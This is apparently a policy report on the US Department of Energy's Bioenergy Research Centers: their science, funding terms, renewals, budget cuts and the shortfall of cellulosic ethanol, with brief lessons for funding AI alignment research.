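# The US Bioenergy Research Centers: What Two Decades of Steady Funding Bought, and What It Implies for Alignment Research

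## What the Bioenergy Research Centers are and the problem they were given

The Bioenergy Research Centers are large research teams that the US Department of Energy has funded since 2007 to work out how to turn non-food plants into fuels and chemicals. A national laboratory or a university leads each center, with other universities, laboratories and companies as partners. The Department's Office of Biological and Environmental Research pays for the centers in five-year awards. It started with three centers and has supported four since 2017.

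In 2006, distillers used a fifth of the American corn crop to make about 5 billion gallons of ethanol from the grain, equal to less than 4 percent of the country's gasoline consumption. Energy Secretary Bodman (2007) gave these figures when he named the first centers, in *Bio Centers Announcement at the National Press Club*. He argued that to replace more gasoline without cutting into the food supply, the country had to learn to make fuel cheaply from the parts of plants that people do not eat.

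### Why plant walls are hard to take apart

Corn grain ferments easily because its energy is stored in starch, which enzymes quickly cut into the sugar glucose. Stalks, leaves and wood are largely cell wall, which is made of lignocellulose, a tight composite of three polymers. Cellulose is also a chain of glucose, but its chains pack side by side into stiff cables called microfibrils. Hemicellulose, a branched polymer of five- and six-carbon sugars, surrounds the microfibrils and links to the third polymer, lignin. Lignin contains no sugar and forms a rigid coat that keeps enzymes away from the other two polymers. Some of the compounds it releases also hinder the later conversion of sugar to fuel.

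Biologists call this resistance to breakdown recalcitrance. Plants evolved it as a defense against microbes and animals, and it is effective enough that a fallen tree can lie in a forest for a very long time before it rots, according to the Department of Energy's *Bioenergy Research Centers*. A biorefinery, a factory that makes fuels and chemicals from plant matter, has to get the same sugars out in days, and cheaply enough to compete with oil.

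### From crop to product, and where the money goes

The costs start with growing the crop. A biorefinery needs a large, steady supply, so yield per acre matters a great deal. The likely crops are grasses and fast-growing trees, which have been bred far less intensively than corn or wheat. Hauling the bulky plant matter to the factory adds to the cost.

The next step is pretreatment, which loosens the cell wall. The factory cooks the chopped biomass with acid, ammonia or another chemical so that enzymes can reach the cellulose. The heat and chemicals cost money, and harsh pretreatment also destroys part of the material and leaves behind inhibitors, compounds that poison the microbes used in later steps.

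Enzymes then cut the cellulose and hemicellulose into simple sugars. They work slowly, and when the Department drew up its research plan in 2006, nobody knew whether this was a fundamental limit or whether better enzyme design could speed them up. They are also expensive to produce. Pretreatment and added enzymes are the two largest processing costs in making fuel this way, according to the Department of Energy (2018).

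In fermentation, microbes turn the sugars into the product. Ordinary yeast ferments glucose well but not the five-carbon sugars in hemicellulose, and a factory that leaves those sugars unused wastes biomass it has paid for. Inhibitors slow the microbes, and so does the fuel once enough builds up in the tank. Removing inhibitors takes extra steps, and separating dilute alcohol from water takes energy.

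These costs are hard to cut one at a time, because a change at one step affects the cost of another. Humbird, Davis and colleagues' *Process Design and Economics for Biochemical Conversion of Lignocellulosic Biomass to Ethanol* (2011) is a techno-economic analysis, which models a whole production process and estimates the price at which the product would break even. It modeled a factory running on corn stover, the stalks and leaves that remain after harvest, with dilute acid as the pretreatment, and estimated a price of $2.15 a gallon. Later calculations for stover pretreated with much less acid, at lower temperatures, gave prices 41 to 77 cents higher, because the milder treatment produced much less ethanol per year. Adding either an alkali wash or mechanical refining lowered the price by 23 to 30 cents. A chemist who improves pretreatment without considering yield can therefore easily make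 the fuel more expensive, and a plant breeder who reduces lignin changes which pretreatment is best. This interdependence is the main technical argument for putting breeders, chemists and microbiologists on one team.

The final product depends on the microbe and the chemistry. Cellulosic ethanol is the same molecule as ethanol from corn starch or cane sugar, but it is made from lignocellulose. In this report, an advanced biofuel is a liquid fuel other than ethanol made from non-food plants, such as isobutanol or a component of jet fuel. Many of these are "drop-in" fuels, which the Department of Energy (2014) describes as close enough in composition to petroleum fuels to use the existing infrastructure. A bioproduct is a non-drug chemical or material made from plants that replaces one made from oil or gas, such as a building block for plastics. The Department also counts new chemicals that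 nobody can make efficiently from oil. The centers first focused mainly on ethanol and later put more emphasis on advanced biofuels and bioproducts.

### How the program began

The Department had originally planned to build four facilities instead, through its Genomics:GTL program, which began in 2000 as a successor to the Human Genome Project. Each facility would focus on one technique: producing proteins, imaging molecules, surveying all the proteins in a cell, or modeling whole cells. The plan borrowed the genome project's approach of using machines to generate data in bulk and forming hypotheses afterward.

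Two events in early 2006 overturned the plan. President George W. Bush announced an energy initiative that heavily emphasized ethanol from cellulose, and a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the program. The committee praised the science but recommended institutes built around a problem, with all the necessary techniques in one place. By late March the Department had cancelled the competition for its protein facility, less than three months after opening it (Department of Energy, *DOE Office of Science to Revise Plans for Genomics:GTL Facilities*, 2006). In a white paper that August, the Department of Energy (2006) accepted that bulk data alone would probably not help its energy mission within a reasonable time, and adopted "a more problem-oriented approach."

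A workshop had already defined the problem. In December 2005 the Department's basic biology office and its applied biomass office brought researchers together in Rockville, Maryland, and the result was the Department of Energy's *Breaking the Biological Barriers to Cellulosic Ethanol* (2006). The participants named recalcitrance as the core barrier and laid out fifteen years of work:

- Within 5 years, researchers would learn enough about existing plant materials to improve pretreatment, enzymes and fermentation.
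- Within 10, industry would have new energy crops, along with microbes able to ferment all the sugars.
- Within 15, breeders and engineers would design crops and biorefineries together, region by region.

The hope was that biofuels would supply up to 30 percent of the nation's transportation fuel by 2030, and the Department of Energy noted that this would take significant policy support as well as technical progress.

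The political schedule was much shorter. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Selects Three Centers for Advanced Bioenergy Research* (2007) tied the centers to President Bush's goal of making cellulosic ethanol competitive with gasoline by 2012, and said they would be fully operational by 2009. That left three years for work that the Department's own roadmap spread over fifteen. Verdicts on the program will differ a good deal depending on which schedule is used to judge it.

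The Department of Energy's first call for proposals, *GTL Bioenergy Research Centers* (2006), came out on August 1, 2006, and offered to fund up to two centers. Ethanol from cellulose was the most plausible near-term candidate, but applicants could also propose work on hydrogen, biodiesel or methane. Officials wanted basic research with "high-risk, high-return approaches." They required benchmarks and an explanation of how each team would change direction if something promising turned up. These requirements can conflict, because a change of direction may make the benchmarks irrelevant.

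More than a dozen teams applied, according to SSTI, an organization that follows technology policy. A panel of 32 outside experts reviewed the proposals. While the competition was open, President Bush added a third center to his budget request, and on June 26, 2007, Bodman announced three winners. Congress also helped shape the design. Senator Pete Domenici had pressed for broad regional centers over narrow specialized ones, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Domenici Praises New DOE Bioenergy Research Centers* (2007). The Senate passed an energy bill that month that provided for seven centers.

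### The five centers

Five centers have existed in all. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee led one until 2017 and then led its successor. The Department of Energy added the fifth, in Illinois, through another open competition that year.

| Center | Lead institution | Dates | Main crops | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint BioEnergy Institute (JBEI) | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, California | 2007 to present | Switchgrass, rice straw in its first decade | Dissolve biomass in ionic liquids; engineer microbes to make fuels and chemicals |
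| Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center (GLBRC) | University of Wisconsin–Madison, with Michigan State University | 2007 to present | Corn stover, switchgrass, poplar; later, energy crops on marginal land | Ammonia pretreatment in its first decade; sustainability from field to product |
| BioEnergy Science Center (BESC) | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tennessee | 2007 to 2017 | Switchgrass, poplar | Less recalcitrant plants; microbes that digest and ferment in one step |
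| Center for Bioenergy Innovation (CBI) | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 2017 to present | Poplar, switchgrass | Higher-yielding crops; one-step processing; products from lignin |
| Center for Advanced Bioenergy and Bioproducts Innovation (CABBI) | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 2017 to present | Sorghum, sugarcane, energy cane, Miscanthus | Grow oils and other products inside the plant |

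The centers differ most in the stage at which they tackle the cell wall. In the first decade, GLBRC and JBEI both looked for a better pretreatment. GLBRC used ammonia, heat and pressure to blast the walls open, while JBEI dissolved the biomass in ionic liquids, which are salts in liquid form. BESC hoped to make pretreatment unnecessary by altering the plant so that its walls came apart more easily, and by finding microbes that could both digest cellulose and ferment the sugars, which is called consolidated bioprocessing. By the end of BESC's run, its researchers had shown that many genes control recalcitrance and had combined digestion and fermentation in a single organism, according to the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center (2017). This was a laboratory demonstration, still far from a working factory, and CBI continued the work with *Clostridium thermocellum*, a bacterium that breaks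 down cellulose at high temperatures.

CABBI's researchers largely avoid having to break down the plant cell wall by engineering tall grasses to store oil in their stems and leaves. A processor could squeeze out the oil and treat the leftover lignocellulose as an optional second source of income.

Funding rival approaches at once made sense because nobody knew which would work best and because different regions grow different crops. But each center may then test its preferred method on its preferred plant and declare success. The first three centers addressed this risk at least once by jointly comparing hot water, ammonia and ionic-liquid pretreatments on shared plant material.

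None of the founding teams can have expected to finish in five years. JBEI's award, for example, covered only the first of the three stages in its plan. According to the fact sheets that the Department of Energy (2007) issued with the awards, JBEI's goals for the first five years were more efficient ethanol production, better enzymes and a better understanding of how plants build lignocellulose. In years five to ten, it planned to develop microbes that make new fuels. In years ten to fifteen, it planned to develop purpose-bred energy plants and a single tank in which microbes would both break down biomass and make fuel.

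### How a center differs from a short award

Most researchers on this problem work under short awards, which are grants of about three years, usually to one investigator or a small team, with no expectation of renewal. The same Department of Energy office offered a typical one, *Plant Feedstock Genomics for Bioenergy*, jointly with the Department of Agriculture in November 2005. Applicants could ask for up to three years of support at $100,000 to $500,000 a year to study how plants build up lignocellulose and how to breed or engineer them for fuel. The notice described a long-term commitment to the subject, but grantees could not count on a fourth year of funding.

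The notice also excluded projects that involved field demonstrations or field testing. That was a reasonable limit for basic genomics, but a team that identified a promising gene under such a grant would need other funding to test whether the altered plant survived outdoors. A center could manage the genetics, field trials and fermentation together. It could also attract fixed investment that few three-year grants would justify. Wisconsin, for example, committed $100 million for a bioenergy building in Madison.

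The Department never meant the centers to replace short awards. Officials wrote in the 2006 white paper that the centers would succeed only if their work connected with that of individual investigators. A center lasts longer than a short award, but at about $25 million a year it is also at least fifty times larger, and it has a far broader mix of skills, so if centers did better, length alone would not explain it.

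Funders of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, face similar questions. Much of this research is funded before anyone can specify the end product, the route or the completion date. The bioenergy program offers nearly two decades of evidence on funding such work. The comparison is imperfect because fuel researchers could always check their progress against the price of gasoline, while alignment researchers have no comparable number.

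## The terms of the money: five-year awards, annual release, renewal and re-competition

The founding teams planned for ten or fifteen years, but their awards lasted five. The best evidence of how far the Department of Energy's commitment went is its call for proposals of March 30, 2016 (DE-FOA-0001540). It opened the competition for the centers' third term, and two of today's four centers began with that term. The clauses that matter to someone designing a long program fill only a handful of the call's roughly 75 pages, and they commit the department to far less than the centers' reputation for steady funding suggests.

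### The size of an award

The Department of Energy expected to have $89 million a year for all the centers combined. Each center had to request between $12.5 million and $30 million a year, and the department would reject any application outside those limits. It thought $15 million to $25 million would be enough and warned that requests outside that range might face closer scrutiny.

These figures left the number of centers open, since $89 million would have paid for seven at the minimum or not quite three at the maximum. The Department reserved the right to fund any, all or none of the applicants. It picked four, an average of $22.25 million each if the full sum arrived.

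The high minimum kept out projects better suited to an ordinary grant. Applicants also had to do significant work in at least two of four areas: sustainability, crops, breaking down plant material, and converting it into products. The Department ruled out ethanol as a target fuel because it thought the progress already made on ethanol could now be applied to other fuels and chemicals.

Centers could spend the money on leases, renovation and equipment, but not on new buildings, so the host institution bore the longest-lived cost. The federal money that helped to justify Wisconsin's bioenergy building, which will stand for decades, has come one year at a time.

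The $89 million did not include all of the support. The Joint Genome Institute, the Department's DNA-sequencing facility in California, also set aside up to 30 percent of its annual capacity for the centers, free of charge. For planning purposes, each center could count on about 12 trillion DNA letters of sequencing and 500,000 letters of synthesized DNA a year. Officials could adjust these amounts as technology and budgets changed, and the institute's data-release rules applied to the results. Reserved capacity is useful to a long project because its staff don't have to compete for machine time every year. The institute also has its own line in the federal budget, so a cut to the centers' cash would not necessarily reduce their sequencing.

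### Five years, released one year at a time

The Department planned awards of five years, divided into five one-year budget periods. A budget period is the single year for which the Department releases money, and every release after the first depended on four conditions:

- Congress had appropriated the funds, and the Department had the budget authority to spend them.
- The center had made progress toward the objectives in its approved application.
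- The center had sent in its required reports. Progress reports generally fell due 90 days before the end of each period.
- The center had complied with the terms of the award.

A center controls the last three of these but not Congress, so a team could do excellent work for two years and still lose its third year of funding. Near the end of the call, officials wrote, "Funds are not presently available for this award," and added that the government would have no legal liability for any payment until the money had reached its contracting officer and the center had received written notice.

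So a center's director in year two had a reviewed plan and a budget for year three, and could expect the money, but had no legal claim to it. The reviewed plan still helped, because each year the Department had to decide whether to continue work it had already approved. That is an easier decision than whether to start something new, and officials who wanted to stop would have had to find a reason.

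Under the call, the legal form of an award depended on who led the center. A national laboratory would receive a field work authorization, the Department's usual way of assigning work to its own laboratories. A university would receive a cooperative agreement, a grant in which agency staff take an active part in the project. Of the current centers, Berkeley's and Oak Ridge's have field work authorizations, and Wisconsin's and Illinois's have cooperative agreements.

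The Department attached a sample of the terms it would negotiate for a cooperative agreement. Under these terms, its staff would approve research plans before work began, review each center's performance every year, and set funding levels based on those reviews "or other BRC program considerations" (BRC stands for Bioenergy Research Center). They could also redirect a center's work, or order the center to stop it, because of performance "or other programmatic considerations." That last phrase is broad enough to let an official end productive work because the Department's priorities had changed.

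The sample terms limited what officials could demand. A technical direction had to be in writing and come from the contracting officer or a named project officer. It could not add tasks beyond those in the center's application or change the project's total cost or schedule. A center that thought a direction went too far had five working days to object in writing, and was supposed to hold off on the work in the meantime. These limits protected a center from extra work but did not protect its budget.

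Centers had to prepare annual budget submissions and supply information to help officials defend the program before Congress, so their results were part of the case for the next year's money, whether or not those results were ready. A separate clause barred centers from spending award money on lobbying.

### Ending projects from the inside

The Department required each applicant's management plan to cover adding new partners and projects and "sunsetting unproductive or completed research." Reviewers had to consider whether the plan contained a workable process for doing so. The Department set no quota and no test for what counted as unproductive, so each center wrote its own rule.

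This clause probably distinguishes a center from a bundle of short awards more than the award's length does. When a three-year grant fails, new money for the problem has to come through a new competition, which a different team may need a year to win. When a project inside a center fails, the center's leaders, who see the work more closely than the Department does, can move the following year's money to another project with the Department's approval.

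The weakness is that the people deciding which projects to end are colleagues of the people running them. The Department partly addressed this by bringing in outsiders. Reviewers looked for plans for external oversight and a scientific advisory board, and the Department added its own peer reviews of the science and management. It is hard to tell whether centers closed many projects under this clause, because projects dropped quietly leave little trace in public documents.

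The management plan also had to show how early- and mid-career researchers would take on responsibility for running the center. This requirement makes sense for a program that might outlast its founders, and few grant programs with a three-year horizon would have reason to include it.

### How reviewers judged the proposals

Outside reviewers judged each application on six criteria, in descending order of importance: scientific merit, the method, the people and resources, the center's structure and management plan, the budget, and safety and security. Because the management plan ranked above the budget, a weak process for ending projects could hurt an application more than a high budget could.

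Like the 2006 call, the 2016 call asked in its first criterion for both firm benchmarks and a readiness to change direction. It eased the conflict between these demands a little by requiring a formal procedure for changing the plan, so that a center could revise a benchmark openly instead of missing it.

The reviewers' task was to compare research proposals. Their criteria did not cover the price at which a center's fuel might eventually sell, or what the same money would have achieved in short awards. The Department did expect companies to adopt some of the centers' technologies, and it listed this as one measure of success.

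After the reviewers finished, a senior official chose the winners and could also weigh the diversity of research across the program, each applicant's approach to patents and technology transfer, and the total money available. A strong application could in principle lose because another center was already doing something similar. That seems right for a program that deliberately funds rival approaches, though it makes a loss harder for a team to interpret.

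The Department also specified that all awards would be new, including any to existing centers, so an incumbent could not extend its old award. It had to write a full proposal, which was reviewed beside those of newcomers. Its earlier results counted only indirectly, through questions about its staff's track record and a separate check of how applicants had performed on past federal awards.

### Two renewals and a contest

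The Department first decided the centers' future in 2013, before the 2016 call, when it renewed all three founding centers for another five years. It reviewed them but did not invite competitors, and each center kept roughly the same budget. The centers had expected something like this when they made plans that ran well past their first awards.

In 2017, the founding centers had to compete to keep their places for the first time. The Joint BioEnergy Institute (JBEI) and the Great Lakes center won again, Oak Ridge won with a new center that replaced its old one, and the University of Illinois won the fourth award with CABBI.

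No lead institution has lost its place in the program's history. Even Oak Ridge's new center kept working on the old one's two plants and its idea of one-step processing. There are at least two explanations. The incumbents had ten years of data, trained staff and shared equipment, and may simply have written the best proposals. Or reviewers may have favored names they knew. Either would produce the same list of winners, so one contest isn't enough to tell which is right. A funder who wants a contest to be a real test, and wants others to be able to see that it was, would do well to publish the number of serious challengers and their scores.

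The winning centers received their money in installments. *DOE Allocates $40M Initial Funds for 4 Bioenergy Research Centers* (Nicholas, 2018) reported the first release in April 2018, halfway through the federal fiscal year. It averaged $10 million a center, less than the annual minimum in the funding call. More could follow within the year, but until it did, a new center had to recruit researchers for a five-year program with only part of one year's budget in hand.

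In 2023 the Department went back to renewal. All four centers passed an outside review of their previous five years, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *DOE announces $590 million to increase bioenergy research*. The $590 million consisted of $110 million for fiscal 2023 and up to $120 million in each of the next four years, if funds were available. Less than a fifth of the total was therefore definite when it was announced. JBEI's host laboratory was more careful, announcing $27.5 million for each center in the first year, with "the possibility of additional funding" after that (Berkeley Lab, 2023).

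The 2023 renewal panel reviewed what each center had done, while the criteria for the 2016 competition directed reviewers mainly to what a team proposed to do next. This difference probably affects how centers behave, since a renewal gives a team reason to finish and publish what it started, while a competition gives it reason to show new ideas. A funder can use either, but should know which behavior it is encouraging.

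The awards have so far been renewed, re-competed and renewed again, and the administration now plans another competition. Whether or not anyone intended this pattern, a team that wins a competition can expect about ten years before the next one, with a serious review in the middle. That is longer than the award's five-year term but shorter than the fifteen years in JBEI's original plan.

### What a center's budget is worth after inflation

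The Department's main budget tables for recent years include the centers' money in a larger line called Genomic Science and don't list it separately. A funding series for the centers alone therefore has to use the amounts the Department planned or announced for each term. These are about $25 million a year per center for the first two terms, $89 million a year in total for the third, and the 2023 schedule for the fourth.

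The table below converts each year's amount per center into 2023 dollars using annual averages of the US consumer price index. For 2008, the calculation is $25 million × (304.7 ÷ 215.3) = $35.4 million. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Centers | Planned total | Per center | Price index | Per center in 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3 | 75 | 25.0 | 215.3 | 35.4 |
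| 2009 | 3 | 75 | 25.0 | 214.5 | 35.5 |
| 2010 | 3 | 75 | 25.0 | 218.1 | 34.9 |
| 2011 | 3 | 75 | 25.0 | 224.9 | 33.9 |
| 2012 | 3 | 75 | 25.0 | 229.6 | 33.2 |
| 2013 | 3 | 75 | 25.0 | 233.0 | 32.7 |
| 2014 | 3 | 75 | 25.0 | 236.7 | 32.2 |
| 2015 | 3 | 75 | 25.0 | 237.0 | 32.1 |
| 2016 | 3 | 75 | 25.0 | 240.0 | 31.7 |
| 2017 | 3 | 75 | 25.0 | 245.1 | 31.1 |
| 2018 | 4 | 89 | 22.3 | 251.1 | 27.0 |
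| 2019 | 4 | 89 | 22.3 | 255.7 | 26.5 |
| 2020 | 4 | 89 | 22.3 | 258.8 | 26.2 |
| 2021 | 4 | 89 | 22.3 | 271.0 | 25.0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 89 | 22.3 | 292.7 | 23.2 |
| 2023 | 4 | 110 | 27.5 | 304.7 | 27.5 |
| 2024 | 4 | up to 120 | up to 30.0 | 313.7 | up to 29.1 |
| 2025 to 2027, each year | 4 | up to 120 | up to 30.0 | higher | below 29.1 |

These are plans, and the actual release in any year could be higher or lower. The index is also a rough guide, since scientists' wages and laboratory equipment prices do not move exactly with grocery prices. Even so, the differences are large enough to matter.

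On these figures, a center in 2023 had about 22 percent less to spend, in real terms, than a center in 2008. By the end of the third term the gap was about a third. The program's planned total roughly kept up with prices, at $106 million in 2008 (in 2023 dollars) and $110 million in 2023, but the Department divided it among four centers instead of three. This added a fourth approach, CABBI's oil-producing grasses, but left every center with a smaller team.

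Inflation also reduced what the awards could buy during their five-year term. Prices rose by almost 17 percent between 2018 and 2022, so a center on a flat budget could buy about 14 percent less in the fifth year than in the first. A funder who wants five equal years of work has to schedule rising amounts. The 2023 schedule rises once, by 9 percent, and then stays flat for four years.

Funding figures for CABBI allow a partial check on the table. Colorado State University (2023), a CABBI partner, put total investment in the center at $237.9 million for 2017 to 2027, or about $24 million a year. If CABBI received close to a quarter of the 2023 money, it must have received roughly $18 million to $20 million a year in its first five years. That is somewhat below the $22.25 million average in the table, which is plausible for a new center.

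The planned amounts for all twenty years add up to about $1.79 billion, before counting the free sequencing or whatever the host institutions spent.

### Two requests to halve the parent budget

During the centers' fourth five-year term, the administration twice proposed cutting their parent, the Office of Biological and Environmental Research, by more than half. For fiscal 2026, the fourth year of the current awards, it asked Congress to cut the office from $870.0 million to $394.9 million. The Department of Energy's *Biological and Environmental Research FY 2026 Congressional Justification* states that the centers would "downsize teams and reduce efforts" and concentrate on the remaining basic problems in making products from plants. Officials also planned to restructure the teams around priorities shared by all four centers.

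None of this would have broken the terms of the awards, because the 2023 schedule listed amounts of "up to" $120 million, all subject to the availability of funds.

Congress rejected nearly all of the overall cut. The administration had asked for a reduction of $475 million, but the fiscal 2026 law cut $16 million and left the office with $854.0 million. President Trump signed the law on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. Judging by the overall budget alone, the centers look safe.

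The Genomic Science line fell from $340.9 million to $260.4 million, a drop of 24 percent, while the office's earth and environmental programs grew by about $61 million. Congress rejected about 97 percent of the cut the administration requested for the office as a whole, but made nearly half of the requested cut to Genomic Science. The centers have no separate line, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop fell on them and how much on the individual grants that share the line.

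The administration proposed cuts again in April 2026. In the Department of Energy's *Biological and Environmental Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, it requested $396.0 million for the office and $136.1 million for Genomic Science. The cuts reflected a choice among priorities rather than a general reduction, since the Congressional Research Service calculated that the total request for energy and water agencies was 2 percent higher than the year before.

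| Millions of dollars | Whole office | Genomic Science, which includes the centers | Biological facilities, mainly the Joint Genome Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, enacted | 900.0 | 319.4 | 92.3 |
| Fiscal 2025, enacted | 870.0 | 340.9 | 95.1 |
| Fiscal 2026, requested | 394.9 | 166.5 | 93.6 |
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | 854.0 | 260.4 | 97.6 |
| Fiscal 2027, requested | 396.0 | 136.1 | 101.9 |
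| Fiscal 2027, House committee | 800 | | |

The last column supports the point about reserved sequencing capacity. The administration twice asked to cut Genomic Science by about half, while leaving the facilities line almost unchanged or raising it. Part of the 2027 increase would go to planning a new capability for editing plant genes.

If the centers received the full $120 million foreseen in 2023, they would take up 88 percent of the Genomic Science line in the 2027 request. That would leave an implausible $16 million for everything else in the line, including microbial and plant genetics, shared data systems, research on critical minerals and a new effort to build synthetic plant chromosomes. If the centers had instead received $120 million in each of the previous two years and kept the same share of the line in 2027, they would get between $48 million and $63 million, or roughly $12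 million to $16 million a center. In 2016, the minimum the Department would accept in an application was more than $12 million.

The House Appropriations Committee did not follow the request. On May 20 it rejected an amendment to take $1.4 billion from the Department's Office of Science and passed its bill 34 to 25, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. The bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, an increase of $125 million. The committee's figure for Biological and Environmental Research was $800 million (American Geophysical Union, 2026), twice the request and 6 percent less than the year before.

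Scientific societies pressed for more funding. In its 2026 testimony to the House subcommittee, *ASM Requests Increased DOE Funding in FY27*, the American Society for Microbiology requested $120 million for the centers, which was no more than the top of the range the Department had announced three years earlier.

In mid-June the AGU was still waiting for the Senate's version. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, and the $800 million is one committee's opening figure, so anyone who needs the final number will have to look for an enacted law or a temporary extension. A late law would not be unusual, since the fiscal 2026 law came almost four months into the year. A delay like that hurts a center director even when the final number is good, because for a third of the year the director has to decide whom to hire and which experiments to start when one possible budget is twice the other.

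### The coming re-competition

In its fiscal 2027 request, the Department of Energy also wrote that it would support the centers' work "while the teams participate in a re-competition of the BRC program." The existing centers would have to apply again alongside newcomers, as they did in 2016. A contest at this point fits the earlier pattern, so it is no sign of hostility to the program. But the Department opened the 2016 contest with a stated $89 million a year, and it announced this one in the same document that proposed to halve the budget line that pays for the winners.

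The Department of Energy appears not to have issued a call for the re-competition by early December 2026. Since October 2025 the office has handled most program areas through one general annual call instead of separate targeted ones, according to the Department's *Funding Opportunities*. The latest annual call opened on September 29, 2026, with up to $400 million for the whole Office of Science, according to the Department's *Energy Department Announces Up to $400 Million for Basic Research* (2026). Four centers on the 2023 scale would cost $590 million over five years, so they would hardly fit within that call. The general call does not cover every program area, so a dedicated call remains possible, and the centers seem an obvious candidate for one.

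The office that would run the re-competition is also changing. *Biological and Environmental Research* (Koch 2026), a presentation to the Office of Science's advisory committee, showed the centers inside a division for biological systems. A new structure, due in June 2026, would replace that division with a single research division covering biology, earth science and energy. The slides did not mention the re-competition, although Koch runs the office and the request to Congress went out only a week later.

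The leaders of all four centers met Darío Gil, the Department's Under Secretary for Science, to discuss the program's impact and future direction, according to the Center for Bioenergy Innovation's *Tuskan meets with leaders at the Office of Science*.

The Department no longer has time to run a new competition on the 2016 timetable before current funding ends with fiscal 2027, on September 30, 2027. It published the 2016 call 20 months before it wanted work to begin. Applicants had six months to prepare proposals, the Department allowed about nine months to choose among them, and the remaining time was for negotiating the awards and starting up. On that timetable, the Department would have needed to publish a call in early 2026 to have new awards ready when current funding ends. A call published in December 2026 would lead to new awards in about August 2028, leaving a funding gap of about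 ten months.

The Department could close that gap by running a faster contest or by extending the existing awards until the new ones begin. Six months is already a short time to assemble a team from a dozen or more institutions, and a shorter deadline would favor the incumbents, who already have theirs. Extending the awards would be fairer to newcomers and would keep the current staff in place. Either way, the centers would enter the contest without knowing how much money the winners will get.

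## Changing the target: from cellulosic ethanol to other fuels and chemicals

The Department of Energy made the centers compete for their third term, and its 2016 call for proposals ruled out ethanol, which had been the program's main goal for nine years. Anyone running a long program will probably have to decide whether to change its target. That decision is hard to make honestly, because a team will ask for a new target whether it has missed the old one or found a better one.

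### Why ethanol came first

In 2007 ethanol was the obvious choice. Distillers already made billions of gallons of it from corn, fuel companies already blended it into gasoline, and ordinary cars ran on the mixture. Researchers who got cheap sugar out of switchgrass would not also have to create a market for the fuel. Gasoline contained about 5 percent ethanol on average that year, half of what most cars could take. Crude oil was expensive and American demand for it had been rising steadily, according to *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025), an analysis by the Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the federal fuel mandate.

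Congress wrote that mandate in its modern form in December 2007, six months after the Department chose the first three centers. The Energy Independence and Security Act set a schedule that rose to 36 billion gallons of renewable fuel a year in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*. Of that total, 16 billion gallons had to be cellulosic biofuel, meaning fuel made from lignocellulose. The law allowed cellulosic fuels other than ethanol, but ethanol was the only one anyone was close to selling.

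### A mandate that shrank to fit the supply

The law required EPA to estimate each year how much cellulosic fuel companies would produce, and to lower the requirement if the estimate was below the schedule. For 2011 the schedule called for 250 million gallons. EPA (2010) cut that to 6 million and predicted that 2012 could be much better. Companies made no cellulosic ethanol in 2011 and 20,069 gallons in 2012. In 2013 a federal appeals court threw out the 2012 requirement because EPA had set it high to encourage the industry, when the law called for an accurate forecast.

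The mandate therefore offered a market to any company that could make the fuel, but it did not pressure anyone to make it.

In 2014 EPA expanded its definition of cellulosic biofuel to include natural gas from landfills, sewage works and manure digesters, provided it was compressed or liquefied and used in a vehicle. Producing this gas did not require solving the problem the centers were founded to solve, because microbes in a landfill have years to break down paper and wood, while a biorefinery has days. Output under the broader definition rose sharply.

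The table compares the schedule in the 2007 law with figures from the U.S. Department of Energy's *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*. A supplier earns one credit for each gallon of fuel, adjusted to the energy content of ethanol. All amounts are in millions of these adjusted gallons.

| Year | Schedule in the 2007 law | EPA's requirement | Credits generated |
|---|---|---|---|
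| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 191 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 315 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 506 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 669 |
| 2024 | set by EPA after 2022 | 1,090 | 1,013 |

In 2022, suppliers reached 4 percent of the law's target for that year. They still beat EPA's requirement, so the policy appears to have worked if one looks only at the last two columns.

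Liquid fuel did far worse. EPA counted a little over 920 million cellulosic credits in 2024 and attributes about 95 percent of them to gas. The other 5 percent comes to about 46 million gallons, or 0.3 percent of the 16 billion that Congress had wanted for 2022. Part of that 46 million is ethanol that existing corn distilleries make from kernel fiber, and very little of the total, if any, comes from the switchgrass and poplar that the centers work on.

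Even the gas now has too few buyers, because the trucks and buses that can burn it already run almost entirely on it. EPA has retroactively lowered its requirements for both 2024 and 2025, the latter in its *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026).

### The ceiling on ethanol

Cellulosic ethanol had a second problem, limited demand, which a cheaper process would not have solved. Most American gasoline is E10, which contains 10 percent ethanol, and the industry calls the difficulty of selling more than that the blend wall. Americans use roughly 140 billion gallons of gasoline a year, so E10 has room for about 14 billion gallons of ethanol. The 2007 law left up to 15 billion gallons a year for ethanol from corn starch. Corn ethanol alone could fill the E10 market, and it nearly had by 2016, when the average ethanol content of the nation's gasoline first passed 10 percent. A company selling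 cellulosic ethanol would have had to take customers from corn distillers, whose process was older and cheaper.

Two fuels with more ethanol than E10 could have taken ethanol use past the blend wall, but neither has raised it much. E85, which is mostly ethanol, works only in specially built cars. It has about 21 percent less energy per gallon than E10, so it has to sell for about 21 percent less to be worth buying. EPA found that its average national price has rarely been that low. E15 became legal in 2011 for cars from 2001 onward, but for years a rule on summer fuel evaporation kept most stations from selling it all year. EPA expects gasoline to contain an average of 10.38 percent ethanol in 2030.

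Planners could have worked out much of this in 2007. If all the mandated cellulosic fuel had been ethanol, it and the corn allowance would have totaled 31 billion gallons. At a 10 percent blend, even 200 billion gallons of gasoline would have held only 20 billion gallons of ethanol. The plan needed either a great many E85 cars or a fuel other than ethanol. But nobody could have known that demand for transportation fuel would stop growing the following year and stay roughly flat, which ended any hope that the market would grow enough to help.

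### What happened to the first factories

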